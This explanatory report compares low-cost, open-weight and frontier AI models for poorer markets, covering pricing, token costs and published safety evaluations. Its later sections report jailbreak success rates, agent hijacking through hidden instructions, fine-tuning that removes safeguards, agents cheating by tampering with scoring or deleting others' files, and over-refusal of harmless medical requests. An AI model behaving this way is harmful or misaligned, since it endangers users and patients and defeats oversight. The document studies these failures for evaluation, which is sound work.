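# Quality assurance for low-cost AI models where safety-tested models are unaffordable

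## What are a low-cost model, a safety-tested model and quality assurance?

A low-cost AI model is one that people choose mainly because it is cheap to use, or free to download and run. Nearly all the models discussed here are large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions, translate, write code and carry out tasks. Frontier models, at the other end of the market, are the most capable ones available at a given date. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that many African developers have turned to Chinese models that anyone can download, and describes their choice as a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. The question for quality assurance is whether people who choose models this way end up with weaker protection against harmful or false answers. Health officials have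 faced a similar question about cheap medicines for decades.

### Three ways to obtain a model

Sellers charge for language models by the token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, in *Models & Pricing*, defines a token as the smallest unit of text its model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. The bill is the number of tokens times the price per token. The text a user sends (input) usually costs less than the text the model writes (output).

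The simplest route is a subscription, where a user pays a flat monthly fee, or nothing, for an app and the developer runs the model on computers it pays for. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, gives the usual consumer tiers as $0, $20 and $200 a month. A subscription suits a nurse with a phone, but not a clinic that wants a model inside its own messaging service, because the clinic's software has to send questions and collect answers automatically.

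For that the clinic pays per token. Suppose its service handles 100,000 exchanges a month, each with 1,500 tokens in and 500 out. Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, so the month comes to $3,200. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash launched in September 2026 at $0.15 and $0.60, as Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reported. The same traffic would cost about $53, or $105 at peak rates. (For its earlier V4 models, DeepSeek's weekday peak includes 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, which is nine in the morning to one in the afternoon in Nairobi.)

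Token prices are only a rough guide to what a job costs, since some models use far more tokens than others to finish it. On one coding test, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task. Franzen notes that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has half the token price but averaged $12.82 at its maximum effort setting, for nearly the same score.

The remaining option is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone with the hardware can download, change and run. Weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns input into output. The user pays no fee per use but does pay for computers, electricity and somebody to look after the machines. The cost depends on the model's size. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, lists the smaller one's memory requirement as 16 gigabytes, which a good laptop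 has. OpenAI achieved this partly through quantisation, which means storing parameters with fewer bits, in this case about 4.25 bits for most of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also free to download, but it has 552 billion parameters, and at 4.25 bits each the weights alone would take up about 290 gigabytes.

Few clinics own a machine like that, so a small buyer of a large open-weight model will probably go to a host. A host is a company that runs a model, often one made by somebody else, and sells access to it. In October 2026 the price tracker *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 22 hosts for one DeepSeek model. Among the hosts with the lowest input prices, a million output tokens cost from $1.48 to $4.20. The buyer pays the host, which covers the cost of the computers. Under a permissive licence such as DeepSeek's, the developer may earn nothing from the sale and may not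 even know about it.

### Safeguards in the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is safe behaviour that a developer trains into a model, for example by rewarding it for declining to explain how to make a poison. System-level safeguards run as separate software on the provider's machines, such as a filter that screens what users type, a second model that checks answers before users see them, or monitoring that detects abuse so the provider can close the accounts responsible.

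A downloaded model lacks these filters because the download consists of weights, which never contained them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the developer's loss of control over the interface. Checks on customers' identity, limits on input and output, and oversight of use all require the developer to control access to the model, which it no longer does after an open release. OpenAI warns people who download its gpt-oss models that in some contexts they will have to add their own safeguards to "replicate the system-level protections" of its paid service.

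Developers can publish a guard model, a small model that screens prompts and answers, alongside the weights. Tse and colleagues concede that anyone who has the weights can trivially disable it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about content filters. Most of the literature on open weights is concerned with such deliberate removal. A clinic has no wish to remove a filter. It is more likely never to have installed one, either because nobody on the staff knew that the paid services had one or because the budget does not cover the computing power it needs.

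Model-level safeguards come with the weights, but they are easy to damage. Fine-tuning is further training of a model on new data, for example to improve its Swahili. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. Researchers have tried to make open-weight models resist deliberate tampering, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo those defences, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to fix. A provider can fix a model on its own servers for every customer at once, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the users who install it.

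A host can still add system-level protection to an open-weight model by running its own filter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested one Chinese open-weight model twice, once on its maker's service with the provider's filter active and once through another company with no upstream filter. Two buyers of "Kimi K3" can therefore get rather different products. The audit cannot show how much of the difference comes from the filter, because the model's step-by-step reasoning was also on in one set-up and off in the other.

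### What a safety test measures

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A good test also includes harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score but be useless. OpenAI uses a measure similar to the refusal rate, the share of answers that a grading model does not find unsafe. Results depend heavily on the choice of requests. gpt-oss-120b scored 100% in the non-violent illicit category of OpenAI's standard set, but 69% in the same-named category of a newer set, which has longer conversations closer to real use.

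Attack success rate is the share of deliberate attacks that work. One kind of attack is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Another is agent hijacking, which targets agents, models that act for a user by reading mail, browsing or running programs. An attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and the agent follows them instead of doing the user's task. The agent may then leak the user's data or run malicious code, as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains. An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. CAISI found that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results.

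Another measure is the error rate, the share of answers that are wrong. Safety researchers sometimes treat it as a separate matter, but it may matter most to a patient asking about a dose. A model can do well on the other measures and still have a high error rate. Under known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers about 98% of the time or better, depending on the category. Without internet access, it gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions. The smaller gpt-oss-20b got 91% wrong.

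Test results also depend on the configuration tested. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K3's ability to develop software exploits, it ran the American closed models in the comparison with their system-level safeguards disabled. This is a sensible way to compare the models' capabilities, but the results do not describe the protected product that a paying customer gets.

A safety-tested model is one with published safety tests of the version that users receive, whatever its price or licence. A model that did badly on those tests is still safety-tested, and its buyers are in a better position than buyers of a model with no published tests.

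### Price, openness and safety

A model's price, openness and safety are separate properties, so a cheap model isn't necessarily open and an open model isn't necessarily unsafe. Open models do tend to be cheaper. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in one online catalogue, found that closed models had a median price 5.6 times that of open-weight ones. But closed developers also sell small, cheap models, and a large open-weight model can be expensive to run.

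A buyer cannot infer a model's safeguards from its price, even when comparing models from the same company. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 at the same price, and both use the same underlying model, but their safeguards differ. Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted specialists in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

OpenAI gives the gpt-oss models away and published a long set of test results with them. Its staff trained gpt-oss-120b to misbehave, to see how dangerous others could make it, and had outside experts review the method. So a free model can be better tested than an expensive one whose maker publishes nothing about the version it serves. Open-weight models also differ in safety. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American reference models, but was potentially more robust against hijacking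 and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. CAISI adds that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Tse and colleagues note that some developers of closed models let customers fine-tune them through a paid service, which can also override the safety training.

### Two questions of quality assurance

Quality assurance lets a buyer who cannot test a product rely on somebody else's checks. It has to establish whether the tested product is good enough for its use and whether the delivered product is the same as the tested one.

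Whether a model is good enough depends on its use. A model that gets one fact in twenty wrong may be acceptable for drafting appointment reminders but not for drug doses, and a refusal rate measured in English may be of little use to a Hausa speaker. Whether the developer's test results apply to the copy a user gets depends on the supply chain. Among the hosts on the price tracker, one of the cheapest lists a 4-bit version of the DeepSeek model, and others leave the number of bits blank. The developer's results apply to a compressed copy only if the compression has done no harm. They may not apply at all if a local firm has fine-tuned the model, or if the tests were run with a filter that the host leaves out.

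Medicines raise both questions. A generic medicine is a copy of an original drug, typically sold for less. Regulators accept it on evidence of bioequivalence, meaning that it delivers its active ingredient to the body much as the original does. That requires a capable regulator, and WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) reports that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for overseeing medicines and vaccines. WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024) distinguishes substandard products, which fail their quality standards or specifications, often through poor manufacturing, from falsified ones, which deliberately misrepresent their identity, composition or source. UNODC's *falsified medical products* explains that the definition of falsified does not cover intellectual property, so an honest generic is not a fake even if the patent holder objects to it.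 WHO estimated in 2017 that about one in ten medicines in low- and middle-income countries failed quality tests, and it counts high prices among the causes because they push people towards unregulated sellers. One response was prequalification, in which WHO assesses a product against set standards and buyers rely on the result. Other responses aimed to lower prices. Tiered pricing means selling the same product for less to poorer buyers. Under a voluntary licence, a rights holder agrees to let others make the product, often only for certain countries. Under a compulsory licence, a government permits production without the patent holder's consent, in return for payment.

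A host that damages a model by compressing it is selling something like a substandard medicine, and a host that sells a small model under a larger one's name is selling something like a falsified medicine. The comparison is less exact when buyers change the product, because developers frequently fine-tune models, often for good reasons, while patients do not reformulate their tablets.

The concern about cheap models assumes that price drives adoption in poorer markets and that adopting these models lowers safeguards. The first claim is hard to establish because open-weight models also run offline, keep data on local machines and can be adapted to local languages. A developer might choose them for any of these reasons and see the low price as a bonus. The second claim depends on what the cheap model is compared with. A cheap model without filters may compare poorly with a frontier model that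 has all of its protections, and still be safer than whatever a clinic would otherwise use. Either claim could also be true without the other. If price drives adoption but the cheap models turn out to be as safe, there is little to fix. If they are less safe but people choose them for their languages or for offline use, making frontier models cheaper would not change much.

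## Does price decide which models poorer markets use?

Nobody has good figures on which AI models people in poorer countries use. Microsoft noted a significant lack of consistent, population-wide data on AI use by country in its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025). Researchers have to rely on traffic from one marketplace, downloads from one website, Microsoft's own estimates and interviews with developers. Price comes up in nearly all of these sources, as do local languages, scarce hardware, payment cards and restrictions on American services.

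### What the usage figures measure

OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use about 400 models through one account. Its study of 100 trillion tokens found that Chinese open models averaged 13% of weekly traffic in 2025 and peaked at nearly 30%, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) cites a New York Times analysis that put the share of all Chinese models at roughly half by the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese companies made all of the top five models at one point in mid-July.

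OpenRouter's shares pool customers from all over the world, including rich countries. They leave out developers who buy directly from OpenAI or run a downloaded model, and marketplace customers presumably care more about price than most. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes American companies beginning to choose Chinese models too. One user told Fortune (2026) that a Chinese model at "a handful of cents" per million output tokens was good enough for code and research when the alternative cost $30 to $50. OpenRouter's figures are therefore decent evidence that price influences developers' choices, but weak evidence about poorer markets in particular.

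Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, counts downloads and derivatives, which are new models made from existing ones, for instance by fine-tuning or quantising. In August 2026 it counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is about twice as high. Alibaba also told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face's 2026 count for Google was 418 million. These download figures come from different sources, so the ratio between them doesn't mean much.

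Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may serve a million people with it. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and models that small are mostly used to sort or index text rather than to advise patients. Derivatives are better evidence of use, because making one takes work. But nearly everything on the site is free to download, so the price of the model cannot explain why developers build on Qwen more often than on Google's models. They must choose Qwen for another reason, such as its range of sizes, how cheaply it runs or how well it handles their language.

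Microsoft estimates, by country, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It starts with data from its own software, then adjusts for device market share, internet access and population. For the second quarter of 2026, it put the share at 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap of 12.6 percentage points was up from 10.6 at the end of 2025. The share also varies widely within Africa. In the first quarter of 2026, the estimate was 23.1% for South Africa and 10.1% for Nigeria, iAfrica reported.

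These estimates cover any AI product, cheap or expensive, and price is only one possible reason for the gap. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity and skills among the constraints. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries whose languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

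Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and puts its use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft, which sells competing services, attributes this to DeepSeek's chatbot being free and not requiring a credit card, promotion by Huawei and others in Africa, and restrictions on American services in some of DeepSeek's strongest markets. Belarus, Cuba and Russia are not among the world's poorest countries, and their high shares seem to result more from those restrictions than from price. Price alone also can't explain the chatbot's success, because the big American chatbots have free versions too. Requiring a credit card can be an obstacle even for people who could pay the monthly fee.

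### Three African companies' reasons

JibuDocs, a Kenyan start-up, turns paper legal records into searchable databases. Its co-founder Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese model using about 1 million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). He estimated that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and said he would not have a business without the saving.

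Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in promoting this story. Radio France Internationale published an independent report, which allAfrica republished as *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). It mentions Kenyan users digitising legal archives with Chinese systems for far less than American ones cost, but does not name JibuDocs or give any sums.

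Simons's estimate is possible for long court records, but high for ordinary ones, assuming the job is to read each of the million files once. If a file runs to 10,000 tokens (about 15 pages) and the model writes 1,000 tokens about it, Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 12 cents a file, or $120,000 in all. The bill reaches $1 million if the files average 100,000 tokens and the model writes 5,000 about each. At its May 2026 list price, GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, would do the same reading for about $12,000 with the shorter files and $97,500 with the longer ones. These sums don't show whether it would do the job well enough, and they leave out the cost of building the product and of later searches. Still, much of the million-dollar gap comes from comparing a frontier model with a small one. Simons also had a reason other than price. He told Xinhua that a major advantage of open-weight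 models was being able to keep training them on a company's own data.

In Uganda, Sunflower gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. According to allAfrica, Sunflower's developers tested Qwen alongside models from Meta and Google, and chose Qwen because it understood Ugandan languages better. Xinhua gives the same reason and adds that Qwen was cheaper and easier to customise.

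For newer work, the developers turned to Gemma, Google's open-weight family. Munga says they switched because Gemma's small models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. According to the French report, they switched because Qwen gave evasive or pro-Beijing answers about Chinese politics. Both reasons may be true. Neither concerns the fee for the model, since both are free, although lower running costs are a form of price.

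Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform, chooses models according to the task. It uses Z.AI's GLM models for coding, data extraction, classification and some customer service, and keeps Western models for complex or sensitive work, according to allAfrica. Xinhua reports that Curacel found comparable results at lower cost for high-volume tasks, but doesn't mention that it keeps Western models for sensitive work. Price therefore decides which models Curacel uses for routine work, but not for work where mistakes are more serious.

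Other developers also cite hardware and data. Michael Michie, who runs the Kenyan start-up EverseTech, told Xinhua that most of his clients pick a Chinese model, citing cost and the country's limited supply of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Banks and payment companies like downloaded models because customers' identity papers and financial records can stay on their own servers. McLeod (2026), in *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI*, interviewed the investor Lexi Novitske, who links the choice of Chinese models to the retreat of American private capital from the continent.

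A rough test of whether price decides the choice is what each company would do if Anthropic cut its prices to DeepSeek's level. Curacel would probably move some routine work to Claude. JibuDocs might too, unless further training on its own files matters more. Sunflower would have little reason to switch, since it needs weights that it can train on Ugandan languages and put on a phone. Price would therefore be decisive for some of the work at two of the three companies, but this is only suggestive. Journalists chose these companies because they use Chinese models, so the sample leaves out firms that happily pay for ChatGPT. It also includes no clinics or health ministries.

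### What a consultation costs

CAISI has twice compared the cost of DeepSeek's models with that of American ones, with different results. In September 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at the time, V3.1, for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. A reader might suspect bias, because the announcement came with a statement from the US commerce secretary that "American AI dominates". But in May 2026 CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

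For the second comparison, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI then compared the two models' costs on problems that both solved correctly, so the results reflect how many tokens each model used as well as the price per token. The comparison therefore covers models of similar ability and leaves out frontier models, which CAISI judged to be about eight months ahead of V4 Pro. The problems came from fields such as mathematics, science and cybersecurity. A conversation with a patient uses tokens differently, mostly for reading instructions and notes rather than for long chains of reasoning.

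A health service with 1,000 consultations a day, each using 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would use 3 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens a day. At V4 Pro's prices of $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, this would cost $5.22 + $1.74 = $6.96 a day. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices of $0.75 and $4.50, it would cost $2.25 + $2.25 = $4.50. The table also includes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Fable 5.2 at their launch prices from September and November 2026.

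| Model | Cost per day | Cost per year | Cost per consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (off-peak) | $0.75 | $274 | 0.08 cents |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $4.50 | $1,643 | 0.45 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $6.96 | $2,540 | 0.70 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $44.00 | $16,060 | 4.40 cents |

The order of the middle two could easily change. A clinic's software sends the same instructions with every question, and developers charge much less for input that their servers have recently processed and stored. At the May prices, this cached input cost $0.0145 per million tokens on V4 Pro and $0.075 on GPT-5.4 mini. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are cached instructions, the daily bill falls to $2.65 on V4 Pro and $2.81 on GPT-5.4 mini, making the Chinese model slightly cheaper. Reasoning raises bills. If Fable 5.2 writes 2,000 tokens of working before each answer, and the seller charges for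 them as output, it costs $124 a day instead of $44.

Whether a model is affordable depends on who pays. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have put $50 million into Horizon 1000, a programme to bring AI tools to African health care, starting with 1,000 primary health clinics, according to the newsletter *AI's New African Order*. If all the money went to those clinics, each would get $50,000. At 1,000 consultations a day, the frontier model Fable 5.2 would use about a third of that in a year. Few primary clinics see that many patients. At 50 a day, Fable 5.2 would cost about $800 a year and GPT-5.4 mini about $82.

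A clinic without a donor has to pay from its own budget. If each consultation costs it $3 in total, Fable 5.2 adds about 1.5% and GPT-5.4 mini 0.15%. Fable 5.2 might still be too expensive for a clinic that runs out of gloves, but GPT-5.4 mini is hard to call unaffordable. A government running a national advice line with 100,000 consultations a day would pay about $1.6 million a year for Fable 5.2 or $164,000 for GPT-5.4 mini, before any negotiated discount.

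Frontier models may be unaffordable, at least for large public services, but not all safety-tested models are. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, are free and safety-tested. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* cites their strong adoption as a sign that American developers could compete among smaller open models. A buyer with very little money therefore still has some choice about safety, though possibly not in the language they need.

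### Languages that use more tokens

The same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others, which the sums above ignore. Before training a model, its developer builds a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common English words become single tokens because the sample contains them millions of times, while a Luganda word that hardly appears in it stays split into several tokens. Less than 1% of internet content is in African languages, a UN official told Xinhua, so most of their words don't get a token of their own.

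Grammar and script also raise the number of tokens a text needs. Many African languages pack subject, tense and object into one long verb, so they have a huge number of distinct word forms, each of them rare. In the standard text encoding, a plain Latin letter takes one byte but an Amharic character takes three. In the worst case, a tokeniser that has learned no merges for Amharic uses three tokens for a single character.

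The effect on a bill depends on how much of the text is in the local language. Suppose the consultation above includes 2,500 input tokens of English instructions, and the patient's words and the answer are in Luganda, each taking 1,000 tokens instead of the 500 they would take in English. Input then grows from 3,000 to 3,500 tokens, and output from 500 to 1,000. GPT-5.4 mini costs $7.13 a day instead of $4.50, and Fable 5.2 costs $68 instead of $44. Most of the added cost comes from output tokens, which are priced higher than input tokens.

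The number of extra tokens a language needs varies between models because each developer builds its own vocabulary. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per sentence in Hausa or Amharic. A buyer can compare the actual cost by running the same page of local text through each model's tokeniser and multiplying the token count by the price per token. This takes minutes and needs no special skill.

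### When running a model locally is cheaper

A clinic cannot afford to run the largest open-weight models, but Willison (2026) notes that a 72.5-gigabyte quantised Qwen model runs on a single DGX Spark, a desktop AI computer from Nvidia.

Running a model locally replaces a bill that rises with use with one that is mostly fixed. If a suitable machine costs $5,000 and lasts three years, it costs $139 a month. If it draws 200 watts around the clock and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds $29, for a total of $168. The break-even number of consultations a day is that total divided by the monthly cost of one consultation a day through a paid service. The machine becomes cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini at about 1,200 consultations a day, and cheaper than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at more than 7,000. It becomes cheaper than Fable 5.2 at about 125, but Fable 5.2 is a frontier model and the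 local model would be much weaker.

Staff costs affect the result more than electricity does. Paying a part-time technician $300 a month raises the break-even point against GPT-5.4 mini to about 3,400 consultations a day. At that volume, the machine would have to generate 59 tokens a second throughout an eight-hour day while processing 10 million tokens of input, and one desktop computer may not keep up. Running a model locally makes financial sense mainly for organisations that already own the hardware and employ the staff, or that have heavy, steady traffic. A small clinic that runs its own model is more likely to do so because its internet connection fails or because patients' records must not leave the building.

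Sharing hardware is a middle option. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Cassava Brings Nvidia’s Open AI Models to Businesses Across Africa* that Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, is adding Nvidia's open models to its computing service so that businesses on the continent can use them without buying machines. A host with many customers can keep its chips busy all day and afford to employ engineers, which a single clinic cannot.

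## Do cheaper models do worse on safety tests?

On most published safety tests, open-weight models do worse than the best closed frontier models. The gap varies with the test and the models compared, and price explains less of it than a buyer might expect. Some tests measure whether a model will help its user harm other people, such as by planning a fraud, while others measure whether it will fail its own user, such as when an attacker hijacks it. The second risk is more direct for a clinic, whose staff are unlikely to ask for help with a fraud.

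### Helping users harm others

In September 2025, CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. One of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight, so the evaluation did not purely compare open models with closed ones.

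GLM-5.2 did better ten months later. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 malicious requests about hacking, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker may not have gained much by getting past its refusals. But the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that did not look malicious, though they involved building working attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser.

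UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, similarly found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But Kimi K3 was less able to do damage than the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the American models, though it still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Poor safeguards do less harm on a weaker model, but cheap models are only months behind the frontier, so this protection doesn't last long.

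Ifeng's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports that Arena, a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 conversations with real users. The requests covered cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox without internet access. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. Openness cannot explain the twelvefold difference between Inkling 2 Small and M3.1 Flash, since all 15 models are open. Arena has not yet run the same test on closed models, so the 15% cannot be compared with a figure for frontier models.

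Repeating requests got more help from the models, but less than a simple calculation would suggest. M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five runs on 68.3% of the requests. If it had an independent 44.2% chance of complying on every run, the figure would have been 1 − 0.558⁵, or about 95%. The model seems to refuse some requests consistently and comply readily with others, so a buyer would want results by type of request as well as an average. Across all the models, compliance was 18.9% for fraud and 11.6% for cyberattacks. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before refusing, which a test of its written answers alone would miss.

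Gray Swan, an AI safety company, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including attempts to jailbreak models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of the chemical weapons attempts and 2.9% of the biological weapons attempts succeeded. The rates were 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released at the same time, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

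### Failing the user

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details, all in a simulation. An attacker can do much less with a chatbot that only answers typed questions and has no access to outside documents or tools.

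CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system kept developing new attacks, the model resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American models.

The same model, GLM-5.2, did much worse on *FrontierBreach*, a test by the AI security company PromptArmor, where 39.0% of attacks succeeded. PromptArmor builds its attacks from methods its own researchers discovered, so developers may have had less chance to train their models against them than against attacks already in circulation. CAISI's result of zero is therefore good evidence about known attacks but weak evidence about new ones.

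PromptArmor tested 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The five best results (lower is better) all came from closed models made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5. Further down, open and closed models overlapped. The open-weight Inkling 2 Small, at 30.0%, was within the margin of error of two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, both at 33.3%. The worst result, 91.4%, came from another closed model, Grok 4.5.

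*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agents for both hijacking and deliberate misuse. It simulated more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. In 1,998 tasks an outsider tried to hijack the agent while it worked for an innocent user, and in 1,878 the user was the attacker. Software then checked whether the damage had happened, for example whether money had left an account.

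Whether a model was open mattered more for misuse than for hijacking. Agents running the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out 59.6% of the misuse tasks, the highest rate in the study. Attackers hijacked them in 41.7% of tasks, about the same as the 40.0% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 and well below the 55.7% for Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which also completed the most harmless tasks (87.0%). Attackers hijacked OpenAI's free gpt-oss-120b in only 28.5% of tasks, a lower rate than GPT-5.4's in the same agent software. But Chen and colleagues do not count gpt-oss-120b among their capable agents, and an agent that often fails at its user's task may also fail at the attacker's, so its low rate is weaker evidence that it resists hijacking.

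Results also vary widely by type of work. In the medical tasks, attackers hijacked gpt-oss-120b 62.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the lowest overall misuse rate at 26.9%, carried out 75.1% of the medical misuse tasks. A health ministry that chose a model by its overall score could end up with one that does poorly on medical tasks.

Some of these differences come from how Chen and colleagues made the attacks. They refined each one until it worked against GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's agent software, then replayed it against the other agents. This may have put OpenAI's closely related models at a disadvantage and made unrelated models look safer than they would against attacks designed for them.

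Agents can also fail their users without any attacker. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, either by tampering with the scoring or by taking a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up disk space and deleted a large file that another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. Two closed models cheated more often than any of the open-weight ones, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

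### Harmful instructions in a simulated hospital

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) is the largest comparison of open and closed models in a medical setting. The study put 72 models in control of a simulated robot attendant in a patient's room and gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient the medicine labelled for another. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

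The median violation rate was 23.7% for the 26 proprietary models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 13.5%, Google's Gemini models 28.0% and OpenAI's GPT models 36.9%. Among the open-weight families, Google's Gemma averaged 64.4%, Alibaba's Qwen 63.4% and Meta's Llama 80.7%.

To check for excessive refusal, Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction into a harmless one. Most models rarely refused these, and across all 72 models, refusing harmful instructions was not linked to refusing harmless ones. But Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions. A hospital could not rely on an attendant that refuses a third of reasonable requests, even if it scores well on refusing harmful ones.

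The exact percentages should be read with some caution. One of the instructions classed as harmful is to increase the oxygen supply on a life-support machine immediately, which would be right in some emergencies. Nakao and Takemoto checked only 45 of GPT-5.4's judgements by hand, and GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested. They switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so models that people normally use with reasoning may behave differently in practice. None of this seems likely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points.

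Two low-cost remedies did little to reduce violations. Nakao and Takemoto added a written reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models that had violated the principles in more than 80% of responses. Their average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Choosing a model fine-tuned for medicine was no more reliable, since only seven of 14 medical models had lower violation rates than the general models they came from.

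### Why the gap exists

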